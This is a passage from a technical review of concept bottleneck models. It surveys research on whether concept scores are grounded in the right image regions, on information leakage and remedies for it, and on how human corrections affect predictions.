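| Embedding | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 |
| Standard | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 |
| Standard | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 |

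The probe on the embedding model's vectors recovers nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the vectors contain species information that the scores lack. The standard model's gaps are harder to interpret, because its rule should receive only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that the gap may arise partly because the rule was trained together with the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. Comparing the two probes on the embedding model avoids this problem, and they still differ by 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with per-image labels.

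With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no barely reduces accuracy. The pattern of yes and no answers still identifies most species, as it would if the model recognized the species first and then listed its attributes. Some researchers have proposed forcing scores to be yes or no to prevent leakage, but that wouldn't help here.

The next experiment tested how species information gets into the scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained models that differ in how much of the photograph each score can draw on. For the restricted versions, they used BagNets, image networks that process small square patches separately. For concept j, the model computes a vector zⱼ(u, v) at each position (u, v), compares it with a learned concept vector pⱼ, and keeps the best match:

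sⱼ(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(zⱼ(u, v), pⱼ).

Training used only the class-level concept labels, and a probe then predicted the species from the scores. The images were 224 by 224 pixels.

| What one score can draw on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72 |
| A patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| A patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
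| A patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

Most of the species information in the ordinary network's scores therefore seems to come from beyond a local patch. But part of the decline occurs because a 9-pixel square is too small to show a wing pattern, and the concept scores themselves get worse. The researchers consider 43 percent close to their reference of 37.5 percent, but the comparison is loose because the first figure comes from class-level labels and the second from per-image labels. With per-image labels, the 33-pixel model reached 25 percent.

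Training on the species labels also changed what the scores measured. When Saralajew and colleagues added a species penalty to the 33-pixel model's training, species accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent. Another source of species information is the length of g, the network's internal vector for an image. A standard score is ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where w is the concept vector and θ is the angle between w and g, so a long g can push many scores to their extremes at once. In a separate experiment, fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 40 to 3 percent but lowered concept accuracy by only about one point, so the two models would be hard to tell apart by concept accuracy.

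### Wings predicted from the head

A model that scores concepts from small patches can still use the wrong patch. Because each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one known patch, Saralajew and colleagues could check where that patch was without a saliency map. They counted a score as correctly located if the center of its best patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part.

| Body part | Class-level labels (%) | Per-image labels (%) |
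|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |

With class-level labels, the model predicts wing, body and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and every bird of a species has the same labels. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because two birds with similar heads can then have different wing labels. Even with per-image labels, the model locates legs and tails poorly. The test includes only concepts that the model correctly scored as present on visible parts, so it doesn't show where false alarms come from.

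The researchers then blurred the part that each concept refers to. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034. That was only 0.017 more than after blurring a random area, and 0.003 more than after blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases, so the small changes in score gave little indication that the prediction had changed.

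The 33-pixel model's scores run from −1 to 1. They fell by 0.437, or 0.355 more than after blurring a random area. The scores clearly respond to local evidence, though often to the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered them by 0.755, and blurring other parts by only 0.135. Saralajew and colleagues advise against comparing the raw drops of the two models, because the models use different networks, image crops and scales. The comparisons with random and unrelated areas within each model are more reliable.

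They also list other limits. They didn't test every combination of design choices, and switching to a BagNet may change more than the patch size. They tested whether the scores rest on the evidence a person would inspect when making a correction, but not whether corrections work. And they studied only CUB, where concept labels are set for each class, so a model can identify the class and look up its concepts. Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays are labeled individually, and two knees with the same severity grade can have different signs, so a model can't work out the signs from the grade alone. The audit doesn't show whether knee models are grounded.

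### Scores from vision-language models

CLIP scores don't depend on CUB's labels, but CLIP often gives high scores to phrases that fit the subject of a picture even when they describe something that isn't in it. Zhong and colleagues show a picture of an Acadian flycatcher, a bird with olive-green upperparts and whitish underparts. CLIP's three best matches were a double green breast band, black-and-yellow flashes in the wings, and a black V on a yellow or gray breast. For a picture of dumplings, the best matches included an egg-yolk filling and visible chunks of crab. When GPT-4o compared CLIP's top-scoring phrases with the CUB photographs, it rated only 36 percent as relevant.

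CLIP also has trouble attaching a color to the right part. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that it spreads a bird's main color over the whole body. For an orange and black bird, it gave high scores to an orange throat, breast, forehead and wing. A linear classifier using CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 attribute phrases identified 76 percent of the birds, although concept accuracy was only 24 percent. Reading the 24 percent as ordinary accuracy exaggerates the problem, because most of the attributes are absent from any one photograph and a model that always answered "absent" would do far better. Still, there was also a gap on two easier animal datasets, where class accuracy was above 90 percent and concept accuracy was 49 and 59 percent.

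*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that tests whether such models can replace human concept labels. It uses three datasets that already have labels: Shapes3D (computer-generated objects of various shapes and colors), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CUB. All the models used the same human-chosen concepts, so a poor list of phrases couldn't explain a poor result.

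Debole and colleagues first compared the automatic labels with the human ones. In the table, the first number is precision and the second is recall, both averaged so that rare and common answers count equally.

| Labeler | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

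All three did worst on the simple colored shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial images differ too much from the photographs in the labelers' training data, since the models have surely learned the concept "red".

They then trained concept models with each kind of supervision. In the next table, the first number is the F-measure for the class, and the second measures how well the concept scores separate images with and without the concept. Higher is better for both.

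| Concept model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free model predicts classes almost as well as the standard model, or better, on all three datasets, but its concept scores are much worse. On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's gender, every automatic method predicts the class better than the model with human labels but is worse at predicting the concepts. Debole and colleagues call the concept measure the area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 normally means guessing. Averages as low as 0.25 are therefore odd, and the figures are safer for comparing the models than as absolute values.

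VLG-CBM on CUB is the exception, and there the detector's labels were also the most accurate, so better labels seem to produce better concept scores, at least on that dataset. Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models aren't yet an accurate substitute for high-quality expert labels. They left larger models for later work because those need more computing power, so the study doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 would label the same images. Also, the study's human labels for CUB came from online workers rather than experts.

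### Tying scores to the right evidence

Small patches and per-image labels both improve grounding, but the first lowers accuracy and the second requires someone to label every photograph. Huang and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy without using location labels. Most image networks average their features over the whole picture before scoring the concepts, which mixes features of the wing with those of the head. Their model skips this step. It learns 2,000 prototypes, vectors that each represent a small detail, and finds the place in the image that best matches each one. Each concept score is a weighted sum of these matches.

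Three more training penalties keep the network's features aligned with positions in the image. One of them moves the locations of concepts closer together if they describe the same body part and further apart if they describe different parts. With one common image network, the share of correctly located concepts was 21 percent for the standard model, 43 percent with prototypes alone, and 70 percent with all the penalties. Bird accuracy rose from 79 to 81 percent. With a newer type of network, the share of correctly located concepts rose from 12 to 42 percent.

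These comparisons somewhat favor the new model, because its locations come directly from its prototypes, while the standard model's come from a saliency method that may be wrong. The penalty on locations can also be satisfied if all the wing concepts agree on the same wrong place. But a separate test supports the result. When Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant body parts, concept accuracy fell much more in the full model than in the version without the penalties, as it should if the full model's scores depend on those parts.

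Selvaraj and colleagues propose training an extra layer to correct CLIP's concept scores, using about ten human-labeled images per class. The training also makes concept scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

| Dataset | Share of concept labels used (%) | Concept accuracy before and after (%) | Class accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
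| CUB | 30 | 24 → 64 | 76 → 81 |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 0.1 | 59 → 77 | 96 → 98 |
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 1.4 | 49 → 81 | 90 → 93 |

The gains are large, but they may come from better look-up instead of better grounding, because making all images of a class have similar scores is what a look-up does. One of the paper's examples also suggests look-up. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, the corrected model's highest scores include "fast," "strong" and "smelly." A smell isn't visible in a photograph, so the model must have inferred it from the kind of animal. Zhong and colleagues' training has a similar weakness, since it raises the scores of all phrases listed for the class, whether or not the image shows them. Covering the relevant part of the image would show how much of either improvement is grounding.

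*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the older worry that saliency maps are unreliable. Its network uses layers that each multiply their input x by a matrix W(x) that depends on x. For any given input, a chain of such layers reduces to a single matrix, so each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual pixels. The resulting map shows these contributions rather than estimates of them. A radiologist could see how much of a score came from the edge of the joint and how much from a marking in the corner of the film. But the model discovers its own concepts, using a sparse autoencoder, so none of them comes labelled "bone spur," and someone has to work out from the maps what to call each one.

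## Does the decision rest on the named concepts alone?

A radiologist who confirms a bone spur checks a yes-or-no fact, but the aggregation rule usually receives a number such as 0.83. If that number also varies with the patient's age or the type of x-ray machine, the rule can use that information even though the score is labeled "bone spur." This fault, called leakage, let a jointly trained model distinguish two sparrows with identical attributes. Even a well-grounded score can leak, because it may respond to the edge of the joint, as it should, and still vary slightly with something else.

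### Leakage measured in bits

The formal definition compares a concept's score with its true value. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about B. Let Cⱼ be the true value of concept j, Ĉⱼ the model's score or vector for it, and Y the class. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, where

I(Ĉⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y),

from inter-concept leakage, where the same inequality holds with another concept Cᵢ in place of Y:

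I(Ĉⱼ; Cᵢ) > I(Cⱼ; Cᵢ).

The right-hand sides allow for real correlations. Bone spurs and narrowing often occur together, so a correct spur score provides some information about narrowing, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

Suppose half the photographs show one species of sparrow and half show another, and all the birds have brown wings. The true value of "brown wings" is then always 1, so knowing it doesn't help identify the species. If the model scores the concept at 0.97 for every bird of one species and 0.88 for every bird of the other, the score is enough to identify the species. The mutual information with the species is 0 bits for the true value and 1 bit for the score, so the score leaks 1 bit.

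The definition measures leakage against the concept labels, so it misses the failure in which a model recognizes a CUB species first and then lists that species' usual attributes. Such a model would have zero leakage because its scores would contain no more information about the species than the labels do.

### Digits without fours or fives

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs even when the concept predictor is trained by itself, without class labels. Researchers had first blamed leakage on joint training, so separate training had seemed to be a remedy.

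Researchers removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then tested whether a classifier could tell the remaining odd digits from the even ones. The only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five." Both were false for every remaining image, so a classifier given only their true values could do no better than 50 percent accuracy. The researchers trained the concept predictor on the concept labels and froze it. A small network that they then trained to predict odd or even from the predictor's two scores was right 69 percent of the time.

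This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four." A nine that resembles a four might score 0.02 and a zero 0.001. Both scores correctly mean "not a four," but the difference between them retains some information about where the images lie relative to each other. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86 percent of the time.

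Mahinpei and colleagues also measured what happens when a needed concept is missing. They generated data from three quantities, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The signs of two quantities determine the answer only when they agree, so a network given just those true signs has an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained concept model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the missing third quantity, with an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the three quantities are independent.

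Giving the model a spare unit for the missing concept didn't reliably prevent leakage, because the unit often failed to learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the other concepts. Removing the correlations between concept representations didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

A concept score that predicts an outcome well is only weak evidence that the concept itself is related to the outcome. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for increased tremors. The score may predict the disease well even if tremors and the disease are only weakly related in the data.

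### Random strings and Roman law

If scores can carry so much information besides their concepts, a model might do well with concepts unrelated to the images. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on ImageNet100, which contains photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They replaced the usual concepts with random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan," or with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The resulting linear concept models still classified more than 85 percent of the images correctly.

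The reason is simple algebra. In the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues and several later designs, a fixed network turns the image into a vector h, a matrix W_c turns h into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into class totals. The totals are therefore

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h.

The two matrices merge into one, so the model makes the same decisions as a linear classifier applied directly to h. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

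Suppose h has only two entries, and the best total for "truck" is 4h₁ + 2h₂. If the score for "wheels" is h₁ + h₂ and the score for "cab" is h₁ − h₂, weights of 3 and 1 give this total. Two random strings whose scores are h₁ + 2h₂ and h₁ could replace these concepts. Weights of 1 and 3 would then give the same total, so the model would classify every image as before, but its explanation would consist of nonsense words.

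This substitution works for any class if there are enough concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for a concept matrix W_c filled with random numbers. Let d be the number of entries in h, k the number of concepts, and w the weights of the linear classifier that the concept model has to imitate. The expected squared error of the best imitation is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

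where λ_max is the largest variance of h in any direction. With 512 entries and 384 random concepts, the bound is a quarter of what it would be with hardly any concepts, and with 512 concepts it is zero. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, but the vector it reads has only 2,048 entries, so the middle layer is wider than its input. Only its limit on the number of weights per class keeps its rule from matching every linear classifier.

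The algebra means that a linear concept model can be just as accurate with meaningless concepts, so high accuracy is no evidence that its decisions rest on the concepts. But the algebra doesn't prove that the model ignores them. The matrices would merge even if every score measured its concept perfectly, and the decisions would then rest on the concepts.

### Does a non-linear layer solve the problem?

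Tapli and colleagues propose computing the scores with a small network instead of a single matrix. A first matrix W₁ transforms h, a function called ReLU sets negative results to zero, and a second matrix W₂ produces the scores. The ReLU prevents the calculation from reducing to one matrix. They also train the final layer to imitate a linear classifier on h, which raises accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3 to 85.5 percent. The linear classifier reaches 91.3 percent.

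With this change, the choice of concepts makes a difference. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowers accuracy by about 25 points, to about 60 percent, which is still far above the 1 percent expected from guessing. The random words name nothing in the images, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from leakage. A vision-language model assigns every string a vector, and a picture of a dog will be closer to some of these vectors than a picture of a truck is. Together, hundreds of these meaningless similarities can describe an image quite well.

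The new formula also leaves part of the old problem in place. The class totals are now

W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ h),

and W_f and W₂ still merge. The classifier is therefore a linear rule on the hidden values ReLU(W₁ h), which have no names. The concepts influence those values only because the network learns them while it is trained to reproduce the concept scores. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to test whether the models trained by imitation leak information about the class.

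They also offer a check that a developer can run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept similarities, converts them into proportions that add up to 1, and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 if all 100 are equal.

| Concepts | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
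| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The check clearly identifies irrelevant lists for everyday objects and for Places365, a collection of scenes. On CUB, the human-chosen attributes do only slightly better than concepts from Roman law. This may be because all the images show birds, so no attribute stands out much, or because the vision-language model recognizes plumage details poorly. In either case, low entropy shows only that the concepts suit the images, and a relevant concept's score can still leak information beyond the concept itself.

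### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues try to limit leakage by limiting the number of concepts that a class can use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_y Σⱼ 1{w_yj ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

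Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes its concept labels from an object detector, which searches each training image for the concepts that a language model proposed for that image's class. The table compares this model with a random concept layer and two earlier designs, all with five concepts per class. The first four columns of results use CLIP as the image network, and the last uses a network already trained to recognize the CUB species.

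| Accuracy at NEC 5 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 68 | 30 | 18 | 25 | 69 |
| Label-free model | 84 | 57 | 53 | 31 | 54 |
| LaBo | 79 | 45 | 24 | 42 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 89 | 66 | 60 | 60 | 76 |

With CLIP features, random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM when each class may use only five concepts. With the bird-trained network, they reach 69 percent, well above the label-free model and only seven points below VLG-CBM. That gap shrank to about two points when Srivastava and colleagues averaged the results over limits from 5 to 30 concepts per class. A network trained on the species has probably arranged its internal vectors so that even a random direction separates many species. Five directions chosen from 512 during training can then identify a bird fairly well even if none of them represents a meaningful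 concept.

A low NEC therefore controls leakage only partly, and how well it works depends on the image network. But it does make explanations more faithful to the model's decisions. Developers often show users only the five most important concepts, even when the model uses many more. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much this omits by keeping only the five largest weights for each CUB species. This changed 49 percent of the label-free model's decisions and 81 percent of LaBo's, but only 0.1 percent of VLG-CBM's.

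### Yes-or-no concepts

A more direct remedy is to give the rule only a 1 or 0 for each concept, as in the hard concept bottleneck model that Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022. The two sparrows with scores of 0.97 and 0.88 both get a 1, so the difference between their scores can no longer affect the rule's output.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this remedy by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a dolphin might get the labels of a tulip. The shuffled labels keep their correlations with one another but carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that uses only what it learns from them should score at chance. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1 percent, the hard model scored 1.0 percent. The label-free model scored 65.3 percent, about the same as its 64.8 percent with the proper labels.

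Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with digits suggests how this is possible. A concept predictor that can't learn anything useful gives nearly the same score to every image, but tiny differences remain. The label-free method magnifies these differences by standardizing the scores before classification, and its linear rule can then use them. The method normally filters out concepts that match CLIP poorly. Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every concept, which in ordinary use would have warned the developer.

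Hard concepts cost surprisingly little accuracy in Park's main experiments, which compared hard and ordinary models with the same image networks. Accuracy fell from 67.5 to 67.3 percent on CUB and from 39.3 to 38.0 percent on CIFAR-100. His own model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but it learns which ones tend to occur together. It assumes that each image belongs to one of K unnamed types, such as "black wings and a black body," and predicts the concepts with

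p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | type k, x),

where πₖ(x) is the probability that image x is of type k. The rule still receives only the concepts. This model also scored 1.0 percent with shuffled labels, and its normal accuracy was higher, at 72.4 percent on CUB and 40.0 percent on CIFAR-100. On CUB, however, learning which attributes occur together may come close to learning the species, because the usual labels form only about 200 different combinations.

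Yes-or-no answers can also carry hidden information if there are enough of them, and eight are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about their digit images than one might expect. In the CUB audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding the concept scores barely reduced species accuracy when the models had learned from class-level labels.

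### Forcing a score to carry only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a model if the value zⱼ can predict concept j but doesn't penalize other information in zⱼ. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

They therefore add the missing requirement. Once the true concept is known, the image should tell us nothing more about zⱼ:

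I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

Computing this quantity directly is impractical, but under their assumptions it can be reduced with a simple penalty,

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))²,

where the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the two sparrows' unbounded scores, about 3.5 and 2.0, toward 3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which drowns out any small difference that remains. Almudévar and colleagues call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model.

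To test it, they withheld some known attributes from the concept list and measured how much a model's internal values revealed about them. If N is a withheld attribute and H is uncertainty, their measure is

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

the share of the uncertainty about N that the values Z remove beyond what the true concepts C already do. One of the datasets, MPI3D, contains synthetic images of objects that differ in seven known ways. The task was to name the object's shape, and the images were chosen so that this required the object's horizontal position, which was not among the concepts. The table gives the leakage measure and, after the slash, task accuracy.

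| Model | MPI3D (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Standard concept model | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Autoregressive model with hard concepts | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Minimal model, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
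| Minimal model, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removes all measured leakage, and accuracy falls to about 25 percent. The autoregressive model, which predicts its yes-or-no concepts one after another, has almost the same accuracy. The similar results from two different remedies imply that the named concepts alone support roughly 25 percent accuracy, and that about 75 of the standard model's 100 points came from leaked information. Concept accuracy could not reveal this leakage, because every model got all the MPI3D concepts right.

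The hard model looks as leaky as the standard one in the table because Almudévar and colleagues measured its internal values before rounding. Rounding removes most of the leaked information before it reaches the rule. The comparison therefore shows that a hard model's unrounded scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, but not that hard concepts fail to keep that information out of the decision.

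The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty lowers the leakage measure only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent, and on CUB from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, which is within the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images. They also found that standard models keep information that is useless for the task. On MPI3D, the standard model's values removed 7.4 percent of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, which has no bearing on its shape. Both versions of the minimal model in the table reduced this figure to zero.

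### How well can leakage be measured?

A developer can't normally use Almudévar and colleagues' measure, because it requires labels for the information that the concept list omits. In 2025, two groups proposed measures that need only the concepts and the classes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published scores, concept-task leakage and interconcept leakage, to four kinds of model. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, averaged over pairs.

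| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The first three rows are plausible. Embedding and probabilistic models represent each concept with a vector, which has more room for other information than a single number. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

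The energy-based model in the last row has almost no measured leakage because it predicts the class from the image without going through its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues instead examined the model's internal values and found that, on Shapes3D, an energy-based model kept as much withheld information as an ordinary network. A low leakage score is therefore weak evidence that the decision rests on the concepts alone, unless one also knows that the rule has no other input.

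Averaging over single concepts can also hide leakage. Suppose the decimals of two scores are each random with respect to the class, but whether they match determines it. Each score alone would then have zero task leakage. Measuring all the scores jointly would reveal the leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that mutual information can only be estimated for continuous values with many dimensions. Almudévar and colleagues' results also show that the amount of leakage is a poor guide to its effect. With the weak penalty on MPI3D, the measure fell by more than half but accuracy fell by only seven points, so the remaining leakage was still enough for most decisions.

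One substitute, the oracle information score, did track their leakage measure fairly well. It shows whether the model's values for two concepts are more closely related than the concepts themselves are, and it needs no labels for omitted information. Across the models they compared, its rank correlation with the leakage measure was between 0.81 and 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on the fifth. The score can help a developer choose among versions of a model, but it doesn't give a value below which leakage is harmless.

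Tests with random concepts or shuffled labels are cruder but easier to interpret, because they don't require estimating information and their results can be compared with chance accuracy. They show how much information a type of model can leak, which may be more than a particular model with good concepts does leak.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga rejects the goal of eliminating leakage. People rarely know in advance every concept that a task requires, and labeling them all is expensive, so real concept lists are usually incomplete. A model without leakage can't use anything the list omits. He trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained concept model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A hybrid model, whose rule also receives 500 unnamed values computed from the image, identified 73.3 percent. The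 two models scored the named concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that the representation of each concept splits into a part C̄ⱼ, which a person changes when correcting the concept, and a remainder Rⱼ. Let R stand for all the remainders together. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

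The remainders should contain everything in the image that helps to predict the class and that the true concepts leave out. The second is localization:

I(Y; C̄ⱼ | Rⱼ, Ĉ₋ⱼ) ≈ I(Y; Cⱼ | C₋ⱼ),

where the subscript −j means all concepts except j. What concept j contributes to predicting the class should be found in C̄ⱼ and not duplicated elsewhere. For the sparrows, the remainder would record the streaked breast, and only C̄ⱼ would record the brown wings.

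To encourage sufficiency, he adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong class when all the named concepts have their true values. The model can then reduce its errors only by putting the missing information into the remainder. He proves that minimizing this penalty is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency under certain assumptions, one of which is that localization already holds. He hypothesizes, but does not prove, that localization will hold, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and reading a concept from the place where the correct value will appear is simpler than encoding it a second time.

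An experiment supports the hypothesis. The researcher picked 22 units in an ordinary network and trained the network with the new penalty, replacing the units' values with the true concept values, but never trained the units to predict those concepts. The units still learned to predict them, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

Espinosa Zarlenga asks in what sense the leaky hybrid model is less interpretable. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid model and the independent model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models that differ only in their random starting values share about as many, 4.5. Without the new penalty, the hybrid model shared only 2.0 with the independent model. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses the named concepts much as the independent model does.

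This comparison can understate the influence of the 500 unnamed values. They have no fixed scale, so a value that varies widely can have a large effect despite a small weight, and hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that they often do. The hybrid model identifies about 26 percent more of the photographs than the independent model but is no better at scoring the named concepts, so the unnamed values probably decide most of those additional cases.

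He also argues that banning leakage wouldn't complete the explanation, because with an incomplete list of concepts even the predictions of a model without leakage can't be fully explained. This is true if the explanation has to cover why a bird belongs to its species, since 22 attributes can't fully explain that. But if it only has to cover the model's decision, the scores and the rule fully explain it when there is no leakage, even if the decision is wrong. In a leaky model, the named concepts leave part of the decision unexplained. A birdwatcher may gladly accept that for 26 points of accuracy. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis has more reason to object, because the decision could depend partly on a marking from the x-ray machine, and nobody could tell from the scores.

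Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern and doesn't try to refute it, but he considers them a general problem of neural networks. In one of his tests, on scene images in 717 classes with about 20 images per class, he randomly switched off 75 percent of the unnamed values during training to keep them from memorizing the examples. His two conditions, localization and sufficiency, also guarantee less than their name suggests. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which he co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can still make predictions worse when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost does.

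The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a separate variable for the information that the concepts omit, so that the named values can stay clean. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model already has such a channel. If the rule is linear, the total for class y splits into two sums,

s_y = b_y + Σⱼ w_yj cⱼ + Σₘ v_ym rₘ,

where the rₘ are the unnamed values and the v_ym their weights. A developer could show the second sum next to the contributions of the named concepts. If the unnamed part had moved a knee from "mild" to "severe," the radiologist would know that checking the named signs wasn't enough, and that she had to grade the film herself.

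## Does correcting a score correct the decision?

A radiologist who corrects a wrong bone-spur score expects the model to give a more accurate grade. Researchers test this by replacing wrong scores with correct ones and counting how many more decisions are correct. Accuracy usually improves, but some corrections make the decisions worse, partly because of how the model converts a person's "yes" into a number.

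### From "yes" to a number

In an intervention on Koh and colleagues' knee model, a radiologist replaces the model's score for one of the ten signs with her own grade, and the aggregation rule runs again with the other nine scores unchanged. The concept predictor doesn't change, so the correction affects only the film she is grading.

The sequential and joint bird models need another step, because their rule takes logits instead of probabilities. A logit ℓ corresponds to the probability

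σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)),

which reaches 1 only if ℓ is infinite. A person who enters "brown wings" means that the wings are certainly brown, but the rule needs a finite number. Koh and colleagues take that number from the training images. "Present" becomes the 95th percentile of the concept's logits, and "absent" becomes the 5th. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, still use these percentiles.

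The convention fails for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 3 percent of the training images, even a perfect concept predictor gives high logits to only those images, so the 95th percentile of the logits comes from an image without the concept. Entering "present" would then give the rule a score that indicates the concept is absent. CUB's usual attributes each belong to at least ten of the 200 species, or 5 percent, so they are just about common enough.

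A correction can also erase leaked information. The rule tells the two sparrows from the earlier example apart by their "brown wings" logits, which are 3.5 and 2.0. Suppose the 95th percentile is 3.6, and a birdwatcher confirms that the second sparrow has brown wings, which the model had already predicted correctly. The second sparrow's logit then rises to 3.6, and the rule misclassifies the bird as the first species.

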